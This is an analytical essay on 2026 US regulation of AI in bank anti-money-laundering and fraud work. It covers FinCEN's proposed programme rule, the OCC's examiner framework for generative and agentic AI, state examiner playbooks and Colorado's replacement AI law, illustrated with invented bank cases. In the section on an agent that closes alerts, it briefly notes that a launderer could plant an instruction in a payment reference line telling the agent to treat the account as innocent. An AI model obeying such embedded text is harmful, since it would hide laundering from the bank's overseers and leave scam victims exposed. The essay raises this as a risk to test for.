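Both versions barely mention customers. Rowe and Strand say that annual reviews of AML systems routinely cover error rates and potential biases, so a careful bank might already measure how often it flags honest customers of different ages or backgrounds. Neither the 2021 statement nor the 2026 guidance calls for this. A customer whose account is wrongly closed cannot complain on the basis of a gap in the bank's file, because the guidance concerns only the bank and its examiner. The customer will probably never learn that a model was involved.

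## FinCEN's 2026 proposal to credit banks for using AI

Ten days before the bank supervisors narrowed their model risk guidance, FinCEN proposed to give banks credit for using artificial intelligence against money laundering. FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act for the US Treasury and writes the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes. It delegates routine examinations to bank supervisors, so banks get most of their feedback on these programmes from examiners who do not work for FinCEN.

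FinCEN announced the proposal on 7 April 2026 and published it on 10 April, at page 18704 of that year's Federal Register, as *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). It is meant to carry out the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, in which Congress asked banks to spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones, and asked the Treasury to encourage new technology. FinCEN has now withdrawn an earlier version from July 2024, which drew 86 comments, many of them complaining of extra paperwork.

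The new rule is not in force either. Comments closed on 9 June 2026, and FinCEN had not issued a final version by early December. Banks would have 12 months to comply once it does, so the earliest realistic compliance date is the end of 2027. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed matching rules in April to spare banks "any additional burden or confusion" from differing standards, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve joined them on 7 July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), from late October, describes all the agencies' texts as proposals.

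### How the proposal would work

FinCEN would separate the design of a programme from its operation. To "establish" a programme, a bank would need risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and continuing staff training. It would also have to assess its laundering risks, taking account of FinCEN's published national priorities, and update the assessment promptly after any significant change. To "maintain" the programme, it would have to carry it out "in all material respects".

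If a bank's programme was well designed, FinCEN and the supervisors acting on its behalf would generally take serious action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not over isolated or technical lapses. In a one-page summary, FinCEN (2026) tells banks that supervisors could bring certain actions "only for the most serious deficiencies" in how they run a well-designed programme. A bank that failed to establish a programme would not have this protection.

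A bank could not earn this protection with a good policy document that nobody follows. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs", and it considers that a programme's design can become outdated. If a bank's own testing shows that a new kind of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its controls are no longer reasonably designed. FinCEN and the supervisors could then act against the bank as if it had never established a programme.

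Before taking significant action on FinCEN's behalf, a bank supervisor would have to give FinCEN's director at least 30 days' written notice, along with the information behind the decision. The supervisor could shorten the notice if it needed to deal with an unsafe practice. An action is significant if the supervisor puts a deficiency in writing and expects major or programme-wide changes to fix it. An examiner's informal remarks do not count. The supervisor would have to consider the director's view but could still go ahead, though it might hesitate to do so against the written opinion of the agency that administers the law. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes the proposals as part of a wider effort by the Trump administration to centralize parts of AML supervision and enforcement.

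FinCEN's director would weigh several factors when deciding whether to act against a bank or reviewing a supervisor's plan to do so. One is how far the bank has advanced the national priorities by giving law enforcement highly useful information or by "innovative activities producing demonstrable outputs" that show its programme is effective. FinCEN's examples of such activities are the effective use of AI, of federated learning (in which several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data) and of other advanced monitoring tools. The director would also consider the bank's size and risk, and anything else the director thinks appropriate.

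The proposal gives banks much stronger encouragement than they received in 2018, when the agencies promised only that a failed pilot would not in itself bring criticism. The new factor would be part of a binding regulation and apply to systems in everyday use. FinCEN also assures banks that experimenting responsibly will not expose them to additional risk of serious action solely because they use innovative technology. That assurance depends on the word "responsibly," which FinCEN does not define.

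FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from replacing a bank's judgement with their own. Suppose a bank, like OCBC, sets its model's alert threshold to suit the size of its team. An examiner could not criticize the bank merely because they would have set the threshold lower. They could still ask whether the choice follows from a reasonable risk assessment, and whether the bank knows, or should know, that it has too few analysts to run its programme properly. For the same reason, independent testers would work to objective criteria. They would still have to be independent of the AML team, which would generally rule out anyone who reports to the AML officer.

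### FinCEN's doubts about model validation

The preamble, which explains the proposed rule, briefly addresses model risk management. In comments sent in 2021, banks had complained that examiners expected them to apply the 2011 guidance to AML systems. FinCEN shares "certain concerns" that this may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks". It adds that it has never issued model risk guidance or been a party to any, although the supervisors consulted it on their 2021 statement about AML models.

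FinCEN invites comment on this position, an invitation repeated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and says it intends to work with the supervisors on the problem. But its numbered questions about programmes and supervision don't mention model risk. In them, FinCEN does ask how the director should take account of innovative activities that produce demonstrable outputs, whether the notice requirement should apply only to banks above a certain size, such as $10 billion in assets, and whether the protections should extend beyond banks.

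FinCEN does not say what should replace model validation if it is a poor fit for AML. This leaves a gap, because the AI factor depends on evidence that the AI works, which banks normally get through validation. The supervisors' revised guidance, issued ten days later, did not offer a replacement either. It dropped the expectation that banks validate fixed rules but kept it for learned models, which are the tools FinCEN wants to encourage.

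### Two banks miss the same scheme

An invented case shows how the proposal, the model guidance and the law on unsafe practices would interact. Suppose the FinCEN rule is in force, and two banks with $60 billion in assets each have recently started offering instant payments. At each bank, a gang recruits 60 money mules. Every mule receives about $5,000 a week from scam victims, in payments of under $1,000, and sends the money abroad within the day. After thirty weeks, about $9 million has passed through each bank, and neither has reported any of it.

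The first bank, the rules bank, raises alerts on large cash deposits and on single transfers above $10,000, and no mule ever triggers one. The second, the model bank, uses a learned model to score every account. It launched the model after two weeks of tests on old investigations and has never sampled the customers who score below the alert threshold of 0.8. The model gave most of the mules about 0.6, so their accounts triggered no alerts.

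An examiner would look first at the design of a bank's programme. A bank that launches a new product has to assess its risks and, where appropriate, change its controls. If the rules bank never considered how criminals might use instant payments, FinCEN could say that the bank had failed to keep its programme established, and the bank would lose its protection. The model bank has a similar duty, since FinCEN mentions the adoption of new risk-mitigation technology as a reason to update a risk assessment. If the model bank updated its assessment, identified money mules as a high risk and used the model to look for them, its design would probably pass.

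FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect everything, so the $9 million alone would not prove a significant failure in either bank's programme. But one of its examples of a material failure is a monitoring system that does not capture material volumes or types of transactions. The rules bank comes close to this example because its rules ignored small instant payments. The model bank monitored those payments but judged them wrongly, which looks more like an ordinary miss.

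If a supervisor still planned action against both banks, the director would have a reason to support the model bank, provided it could show results. Suppose that during those thirty weeks the model's alerts led to 500 suspicious activity reports, compared with 300 under the old rules, and that police asked for the underlying records in 40 cases. The police requests are better evidence than the reports, because a bank can always file more reports. The rules bank would get no credit for technology, but lacking it would not be a breach, since the proposal does not require any particular tool.

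The model bank is worse off than the rules bank under the model guidance. The guidance applies to the model bank because its model is a complex statistical method and the bank is above the $30 billion threshold, but it does not cover the rules bank's fixed rules. Two weeks of tests on old cases would be weak validation for such an important system. But falling short of the guidance will not in itself bring criticism, so an examiner would still need to find a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

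The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets supervisors order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Courts have usually looked for a departure from prudent banking that exposes the bank to an abnormal risk of loss. Since October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC have been moving towards a narrower test that focuses on material financial harm. In this case the scam victims lost the money and the banks did not, so an examiner would have trouble calling either bank's monitoring unsafe on this ground unless a large fine was likely.

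Under a stricter AML provision of the same Act, a bank's supervisor must issue a cease-and-desist order if the bank fails to establish and maintain a Bank Secrecy Act compliance programme, or fails to correct a problem with it that the supervisor has already reported. FinCEN cannot remove that duty by regulation. Its proposed limits would also bind supervisors only when they use the authority it delegates to them, so the supervisors' matching proposals matter. The Federal Reserve's proposal, for example, would also focus its own supervision and enforcement on significant or systemic failures.

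Neither bank would be likely to face serious action over the missed scheme alone, but ignoring a warning could change that. FinCEN says a bank puts itself at risk if it does not reasonably address signs that its programme is not working, whether they come from testers, examiners, staff or its own performance figures. If an analyst at the model bank had complained in the tenth week that the model was missing accounts with many small instant payments, and managers had done nothing, the bank's position would be far worse.

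This gives banks a reason not to test thoroughly, because a bank that does will find more problems and then have to fix them or answer for them. The model bank had no warning partly because it never sampled the accounts below its threshold. In 2018, FinCEN fined U.S. Bank $185 million after the bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce. The bank's own testing had shown that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity, but it stopped the testing and kept the caps. The phrase "should know" in FinCEN's proposal would help against a bank that avoids looking for problems, but FinCEN would have done more to encourage good models by saying plainly that the credit for AI depends on testing what the AI misses.

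### Recent penalties

The proposal would still allow FinCEN to punish the failures behind the largest recent penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. The Justice Department said that the bank had left about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. That is a systemic failure, and the proposal would not affect criminal liability. FinCEN's director would be unlikely to decide that a good model for the other 8% made up for it.

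In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier FinCEN case. The proposed limits on enforcement would not have protected the firm, because they cover only banks. By FinCEN's count, the programme requirements would apply to about 369,000 businesses, including casinos and jewellery dealers, but only about 9,000 of them are banks or credit unions.

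New York's Department of Financial Services fined Swedbank $50 million in July 2026 for withholding information from the department, not for the underlying AML conduct. FinCEN's proposal would not require state authorities like this one to consult FinCEN.

So the proposal would make little difference to the cases that reach the newspapers. It would mainly affect the findings that examiners give to banks, which are also what the banks complained about in 2021. Because those findings are confidential, outsiders will have almost no way to see how often using AI changed a decision in a bank's favour.

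### Credit for adoption or for results

Some members of Congress want FinCEN to go further. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson, both Republicans, wrote to FinCEN's director on 9 June 2026. They put the annual cost of compliance at an estimated $59 billion and argue that compliance is no longer tied to results (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports their claim that banks produce tens of millions of low-value filings to protect themselves. They also complain that regulators have too often discouraged AI or demanded "parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale".

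There is a good argument for promising to weigh a new system's successes. A bank that keeps its old rules and misses a launderer can say that it did what other banks do, but a bank that switches to a model and misses the same launderer has to explain the switch. An examiner who sees only the failure will push banks towards the old system even when the new one is better, and the promise partly corrects that.

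The lawmakers' two requests conflict, however. A bank that skips the parallel run of its old and new systems saves money but has less to show the director as a demonstrable output. Agreeing in advance on an end date for the parallel run would address most of the complaint about cost and still produce the evidence.

The case against the AI factor is that banks may get credit for buying AI whether or not it helps catch criminals. FinCEN's wording offers some protection because it calls for outputs that show effectiveness. The fact sheet describes the test more loosely, as whether a bank is employing "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence" that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness. Compliance officers could easily read that as advice to buy such tools.

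Even the stricter wording leaves a problem, because the results a bank can most easily demonstrate are those that make a model look good. The learned model in the Rwandan simulation was usually right when it raised an alert, but it missed almost all the laundering. A real bank with such a model could honestly tell the director that its alerts were usually right without ever knowing about the laundering it missed.

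Feedback from the police would be a better test, and FinCEN does include highly useful information for law enforcement in the same factor as AI. FinCEN is well placed to provide the feedback that banks lack, since it receives their reports and works with the agencies that use them. If it told banks which reports had helped an investigation, a bank could compare the reports from its model with those from its rules, and the credit would rest on firmer evidence than the bank's own account.

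Smaller firms may also wonder whether a factor that names AI is fair to them. The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade association of financial-technology companies and banks, asked the agencies for "technology-neutral" reform along with responsible adoption of new compliance tools. A neutral rule would reward a bank for catching criminals by any method. FinCEN partly addresses this by accepting that new technology may not suit small institutions, and that a community bank may rely on what its staff know about local customers and businesses. The director would also allow for a bank whose low-risk customers give it little to report. It would be simpler to drop the list of technologies and give credit for results.

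Critics of lighter supervision also have a broader argument. On 3 December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies concluded that the United States is falling short in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Appel (2026), *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*. Supporters of the proposal can reply that these bodies were judging the current system, with its heavy paperwork. FinCEN expects banks to spend about as much as they do now but to spend it on higher risks, which will help only if they judge those risks well.

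### What customers can expect

FinCEN considered customers who lose their accounts. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires it to consider people with little access to banking, and its director would do the same before acting against a bank. FinCEN hopes that a risk-based approach will lead banks to judge customers case by case instead of closing the accounts of whole categories of people. It also cites the president's executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking".

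The proposal would not require a bank to count the honest customers its model flags or to report how many accounts it closes by mistake. In its economic analysis, FinCEN says that effects on customers are not readily quantifiable, and it does not estimate them in detail. A bank could present its confirmed money mules to FinCEN's director as evidence of effectiveness, so a model that found more mules by flagging more foreign students would look successful even if the bank also closed more innocent students' accounts.

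Customers may get more from a separate joint statement on what banks can tell them, which FinCEN and the four federal supervisors of banks and credit unions issued on 2 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank must still keep any suspicious activity report secret, but it may discuss the underlying facts, ask a customer where some money came from, and say that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud. This could give an honest customer whose account has been frozen a first chance to explain an unusual payment before the bank decides what to do. The statement does not change the law, though, so banks can generally still say nothing.

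## US examiners and generative or agentic AI

FinCEN wants to give banks credit for using AI, but the supervisors left generative and agentic systems out of their April 2026 model guidance. Over the next six months, examiners asked banks about these systems instead. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about human oversight, outside vendors, plans for failures and "kill switches" for shutting a system down. Tolomia (2026) describes this as mainly fact-finding and adds that the agencies had not required any particular practice. Banks that are asked about kill switches will probably install them anyway.

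In a risk report in May, the OCC said that AI both helps fraudsters and helps defend against them. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that written guidance would follow.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) as Bulletin 2026-54, with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title comes from President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 2 October 2026, which replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" without making any claim about how capable a system is. The OCC says that, consistent with the order, it supports "reasonable adoption" of the technology and will offer banks a model of best practice. It also expects AI to make supervision more efficient and reduce undue burdens on banks, so it used AI to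 help prepare the framework. A human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The OCC lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the AI uses that examiners may look at, and better detection of fraud and financial crime among the benefits. It says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other AI models. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not decide separately how much AI risk to accept. For example, if an AI system refuses honest borrowers, the bank should handle that as a credit and compliance risk, just as if a loan officer had refused them.

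### Consequence instead of sophistication

A bank may rank its uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the AI has to act, and how closely people monitor it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

This partly undoes the April decision to leave fixed rules out of model risk management. A bank might run a program that freezes an account whenever three strangers pay into it on the same day. The program is not a model under the April guidance, but judging by the OCC's example, it could count as an agent. An examiner could then consider it high-risk because it cuts customers off from their money before anyone has reviewed the case.

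According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also suggests weighing how easily a bank can reverse a decision, how the decision affects customers, how sensitive the data are and whether anyone can explain the result. Reversibility matters in fraud work because a bank can rarely recover a payment that has reached a fraudster abroad. It can release a wrongly blocked payment within the hour, but the customer may already have missed a house purchase.

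### Approval, monitoring and validation

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences of the system's actions, how easily the bank can undo them, how autonomous the system is and how many cases it handles.

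Payment-fraud checks usually run too fast for a person to approve each decision, so staff can only watch the results and stop the system if something goes wrong. Money-laundering alerts leave time for approval, but the number of alerts makes it difficult.

The OCC says that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for validation, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks. One reason is that generative systems are often non-deterministic, meaning they can give different answers when they process the same file twice. Another is that vendors may keep updating the underlying model, so a bank that validated its system in March could be running a different one in May, before its next annual review.

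Those are good reasons to test more often but poor reasons to test less independently, yet the OCC lists independence among the things a bank may adapt. The 2011 guidance relied on people with no stake in a model to challenge it, and a team that has just announced how many hours its new agent will save has a stake in that agent.

The bank may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. The opinion piece in American Banker that criticized the April guidance suggests a useful test, which is whether a bank could tell its regulator, without making a phone call first, which individual is responsible for each agent in its critical processes. A committee or department does not count. Anti-money-laundering law already requires a responsible compliance officer, but that officer may not know that a vendor recently changed the model.

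### What "may" means

The framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its language is almost entirely permissive. Examiners "may" use it, and a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible harm grows. Some of its firmer sentences limit examiners, such as the instruction not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Another firm sentence is about banks, which should use their existing risk management to identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that AI adds.

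Guidance with little legal force can still change what banks do. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such documents. A bank's lawyers will read the examiners' list and prepare an answer to each item.

As under the April guidance, an examiner who finds a badly controlled AI agent would need a breach of law or an unsafe practice to make a formal finding. However, an OCC rule, republished on the website CustomsMobile, lets examiners cite guidance in some situations as an example of sound conduct.

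Examiners may also use the framework, adjusted for size and complexity, at community banks, which the April guidance mostly does not apply to. This matters because a small bank can buy an agent from a vendor as easily as a large one can, but has fewer people to test it.

### An agent that closes alerts

A hypothetical national bank shows how the framework might work. Its rules raise 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month, of which about 300 deserve a suspicious activity report. The bank buys a language-model agent to close the alerts that look innocent and write a short explanation for each. The agent closes 8,000 alerts a month and passes 2,000 to analysts. If an analyst would spend twenty minutes on each alert, that saves about 2,670 hours of work a month.

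The bank should first write down what the agent may do, because the agent's risk depends mostly on its permissions. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, proposes three risk tiers. The high tier covers anything that directly touches anti-money-laundering work, credit decisions, capital or customer outcomes. The medium tier covers systems that inform human decisions with material consequences, and the low tier covers drafting, summarizing and internal tools. The table applies these tiers to one agent as its permissions grow. The placements are a reasonable interpretation, not the OCC's own.

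| What the agent may do | Tier | Human check | Most important test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the file for an analyst | Medium | The analyst decides | Do the summaries match the file? |
| Recommend that an analyst close the alert | High | The analyst approves each closure | Do analysts notice wrong recommendations? |
| Close the alert itself | High | Staff monitor, and can stop the agent and reopen alerts | How many reportable cases does it close? |
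| Close alerts and restrict accounts | High | A person approves each restriction | How many honest customers does it restrict, and who are they? |

The first row is debatable because Meghji puts summarizing in the low tier. But when an analyst relies on a summary to decide whether to report a customer, errors in it can have serious consequences. The exaggerated summaries in OCBC's tests also support the higher tier.

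The obvious safeguard for the third row is to have a person approve every closure, but after a few weeks most people would stop reading carefully and their approval would change nothing. If the agent wrongly closed 2% of the reportable cases, or six a month, someone who approved 210 closures a day would see a wrong one about once every six working days, always with a plausible explanation attached. At two minutes each, 8,000 approvals would take about 270 hours a month, so the bank would still save roughly 2,400 hours a month.

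It would be more sensible to require approval only for the closures that could do the most harm, such as those for customers the bank has reported before, and to monitor the rest. This works only if the monitoring can detect a bad agent, which is difficult.

Before launch, the bank can run the agent on old alerts whose outcome it knows. It must first remove the old analysts' notes from the files, or the agent can copy their conclusions. If the agent would have closed 12 of 600 alerts that ended in reports, it missed 2%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, or about ten cases a month. The bank should also run each alert several times to see whether the agent's decision changes. When the vendor updates the model, the bank can repeat the test in a day or two, which answers much of the complaint that validation delays better tools.

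After launch, a bank would naturally check the agent by reopening a random sample of closed alerts, but such samples tend to miss rare errors, as do samples of unflagged customers. If reviewers reopened 400 alerts and found nothing wrong, the agent could still be closing 60 reportable cases a month, a fifth of the total.

A better check is to plant known cases. Each month the bank takes 100 old alerts that led to reports, changes the names and dates, and mixes them with the live ones. The agent would close about two of them at its original error rate. If it began to close a fifth of all reportable cases, it would close about twenty of the planted ones, and the owner would know within the month. A random sample of 400 would then turn up about three wrong closures, which would be easier to dismiss as bad luck.

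Planted cases contain only the kinds of laundering that the bank has caught before, so the bank also needs analysts who have not seen the agent's explanations to fully investigate some of the alerts it closed. The bank should also test whether customers can manipulate the agent. Customers write the reference lines of their payments, and a launderer could use one to instruct the agent to treat the account as innocent. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC regards the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit.

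Honest customers would mostly gain from this agent, since it would clear them without an analyst going through their affairs. The risk to them is being among the 2,000 alerts it passes on. If the agent accepted a pensioner's explanation more readily than a foreign student's, more foreign students would be sent to analysts, and some would lose their accounts. A bank could test for this by changing only the nationality in the file, as the UBS researchers changed the country in their simulated data. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC lists customer impact as a factor in ranking a use, and customer remediation as something managers may report on. This offers customers more than the April guidance does, but it is optional and customers cannot demand it.

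### State examiners

The OCC supervises national banks. State agencies supervise state-chartered banks, together with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. These make up about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). On 16 September the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC called its own framework the first of its kind, but it came seven weeks after the playbook.

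State regulators' AI exam playbook for banks covers generative AI, according to the trade news site PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). It also applies to financial-technology companies, which matters for fraud checks because many payment firms hold state licences and have no federal bank supervisor.

By November the states were making AI part of routine supervision, and PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warned firms to expect to be asked where they use AI, a question many would struggle to answer. Meghji tells bankers that their fraud software, call centres and loan-pricing tools all run models they have never listed. A small bank may not know that its vendor's last update added a language model to the alert screen.

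The question is a good place to start because nobody can test an agent they do not know about. It also makes optional guidance less unfair to careful banks, which have documents for examiners to criticize while careless banks have none.

### A lighter touch for low-risk uses

In a speech on 7 July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that low-risk uses of AI should get lighter regulatory treatment and described working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). The practical case for lighter treatment is strong because examiners' time is limited, and reviewing a tool that drafts meeting notes leaves less time to review one that decides which alerts an analyst sees. The banks' complaints about validating sanctions rules for names that nobody would use show what happens when examiners don't distinguish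 between low-risk and high-risk uses.

Bowman's approach is easy to combine with the OCC's ranking by consequence, but a tool's tier can become outdated when its use changes. For example, a bank may approve an agent as a drafting aid, with light checks. Six months later, when analysts trust it, someone may let it close alerts "below a certain score". The agent should then move to a higher tier, even though the software is the same. The OCC suggests that banks "may" reassess a tool when its use changes materially. That wording should be firmer, because one person can change an agent's permissions in a few minutes.

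### Would firm rules be better?

Some officials want more than optional questions. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) contrasts the state attorneys general's September warning with the position of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The worry is that banks will treat the absence of rules as permission. An agent that saves 2,670 hours a month pays for itself at once, while scam victims whom the bank may never hear about bear the losses from its mistakes. The bank therefore has little reason to look hard for those mistakes.

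The usual objection to specific guidance is that it would soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators have signalled this view, but insists that banks must face the risks anyway. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC takes something of a middle course by publishing a "living document" that it expects to update regularly, which keeps the guidance current but gives banks nothing firm to rely on.

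There is little evidence that silence has led to neglect. Examiners were asking about AI throughout the supposed silence, and the institutions that GAO interviewed in 2025 said they were more cautious where the rules were unclear. But banks could not yet buy agents as capable as today's, and the attorneys general are worried about less cautious banks.

The argument that rules will become obsolete holds for some rules but not others. At the invented bank, a rule that a person must approve every closed alert would take 270 hours a month and catch very little. A duty to know how many reportable cases the agent closes would not become outdated in the same way, because it would apply equally to fixed rules, decision trees or whatever vendors sell next year. The same is true of a duty to name the person who can switch the system off. Supervisors could require both without predicting how the technology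 will change, but so far they have only suggested them.

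## Colorado's AI law and US duties to explain a refusal of credit

Federal examiners review a bank's models to protect the bank, and their guidance gives customers no rights. Other US rules are meant to protect customers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law of 1974, requires lenders to tell people why they were refused credit. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

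### How Colorado's law changed

The 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, those that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people, such as whether they got a loan or a job. A company that used one had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

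In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the Act, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

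The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier law's impact assessments and its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a company cannot defend itself by blaming the software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law. But the Justice Department's main argument hardly fits the new text, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

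The lawsuit is part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. Neither can override a state law; only a court or Congress can. National banks also have an argument that xAI lacked, because an OCC regulation lets them lend without regard to state laws that prescribe the content of credit documents, and Colorado's notice requirement is arguably such a law. Whether courts would accept it is hard to predict, because in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to compare each state law with past cases on how far states may interfere with national banks. A bank chartered by Colorado generally could not make this argument.

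### What the 2026 Act requires

The Act covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, recommendation or similar output, if that output "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result. Financial and lending services are among the covered subjects. Unlike the federal model guidance, the Act has no general exception for fixed rules, so a simple program that rejects loan applicants can fall under it.

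A bank must tell customers that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against a customer, the bank has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell the customer how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A customer who asks gets the types and sources of the data, plus instructions for requesting the data itself. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, describes a slightly broader duty to show customers all the data behind a refusal.

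The customer can then correct wrong data that went into a score or prediction, but has no right to correct the score or prediction itself. The customer can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

Software vendors must tell the bank about the system's known limits, the categories of training data and any material update. Small banks have struggled to get this information. The Act does not require the vendor or the bank to prove that the system is accurate, so a bank could meet every duty in the Act with a model that nobody has validated.

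Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and customers cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take it to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for the first year. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's letter on the draft rules, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding and wants a grace period of at least twelve months.

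The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is stricter than the statute. A company would have to give the main reasons for a bad outcome, and "internal standards" would not count as a reason. If a risk score was a main reason, the company would have to disclose the score. The draft gives the example of a tenant who scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. A company that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision would be breaking the law. The department revised the draft on 6 October, so the final wording may differ.

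### The exception for fraud and money-laundering checks

The Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from its definition of a consequential decision, and it treats money-laundering controls the same way. A bank that closes an account because a model flags the customer as a possible money mule therefore owes the customer neither a notice nor a chance of human review, though it would owe both if the model had predicted that the customer would be unprofitable. Many customers who lose an account would never receive a notice like one sample in the August draft, which begins "Bank ABC closed your checking account." The vendor has no duty to describe the software's limits unless the bank also uses the software for a covered decision.

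The 2024 Act's exemption was narrower. It covered anti-fraud technology only if the technology did not use facial recognition, and it did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The Act would therefore probably have covered a fraud score that led to someone being refused a loan. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), whose draft led to the new law, proposed a broad exception that put fraud, money laundering and sanctions in one clause. The legislature separated them and kept a limit on facial recognition only for sanctions checks.

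Banks have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since explaining a fraud model to every rejected applicant would also explain it to thieves. But a separate clause in the Act already exempts companies from giving explanations that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of legally required fraud and money-laundering programmes. The broader exception also removes the correction of wrong data and the human review, both of which a bank can offer an honest customer without revealing much about its model.

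### The clause for banks that disappeared

Senate Bill 24-205 treated a bank as fully compliant if a state or federal supervisor examined it under published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI. The guidance or regulations had to impose requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. They also had to require the bank to regularly audit its systems for compliance with anti-discrimination law and reduce any algorithmic discrimination.

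The federal model risk guidance of April 2026 would not have qualified, because it does not require audits for discrimination. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank could argue that the legislature must have accepted that a non-binding document could count, since the clause mentioned guidance as well as regulations and guidance is never strictly binding. But it is difficult to call something a requirement when the agencies promise not to criticize banks for ignoring it. The 2011 guidance did not require discrimination audits either, so the clause was probably less useful to banks than it seemed.

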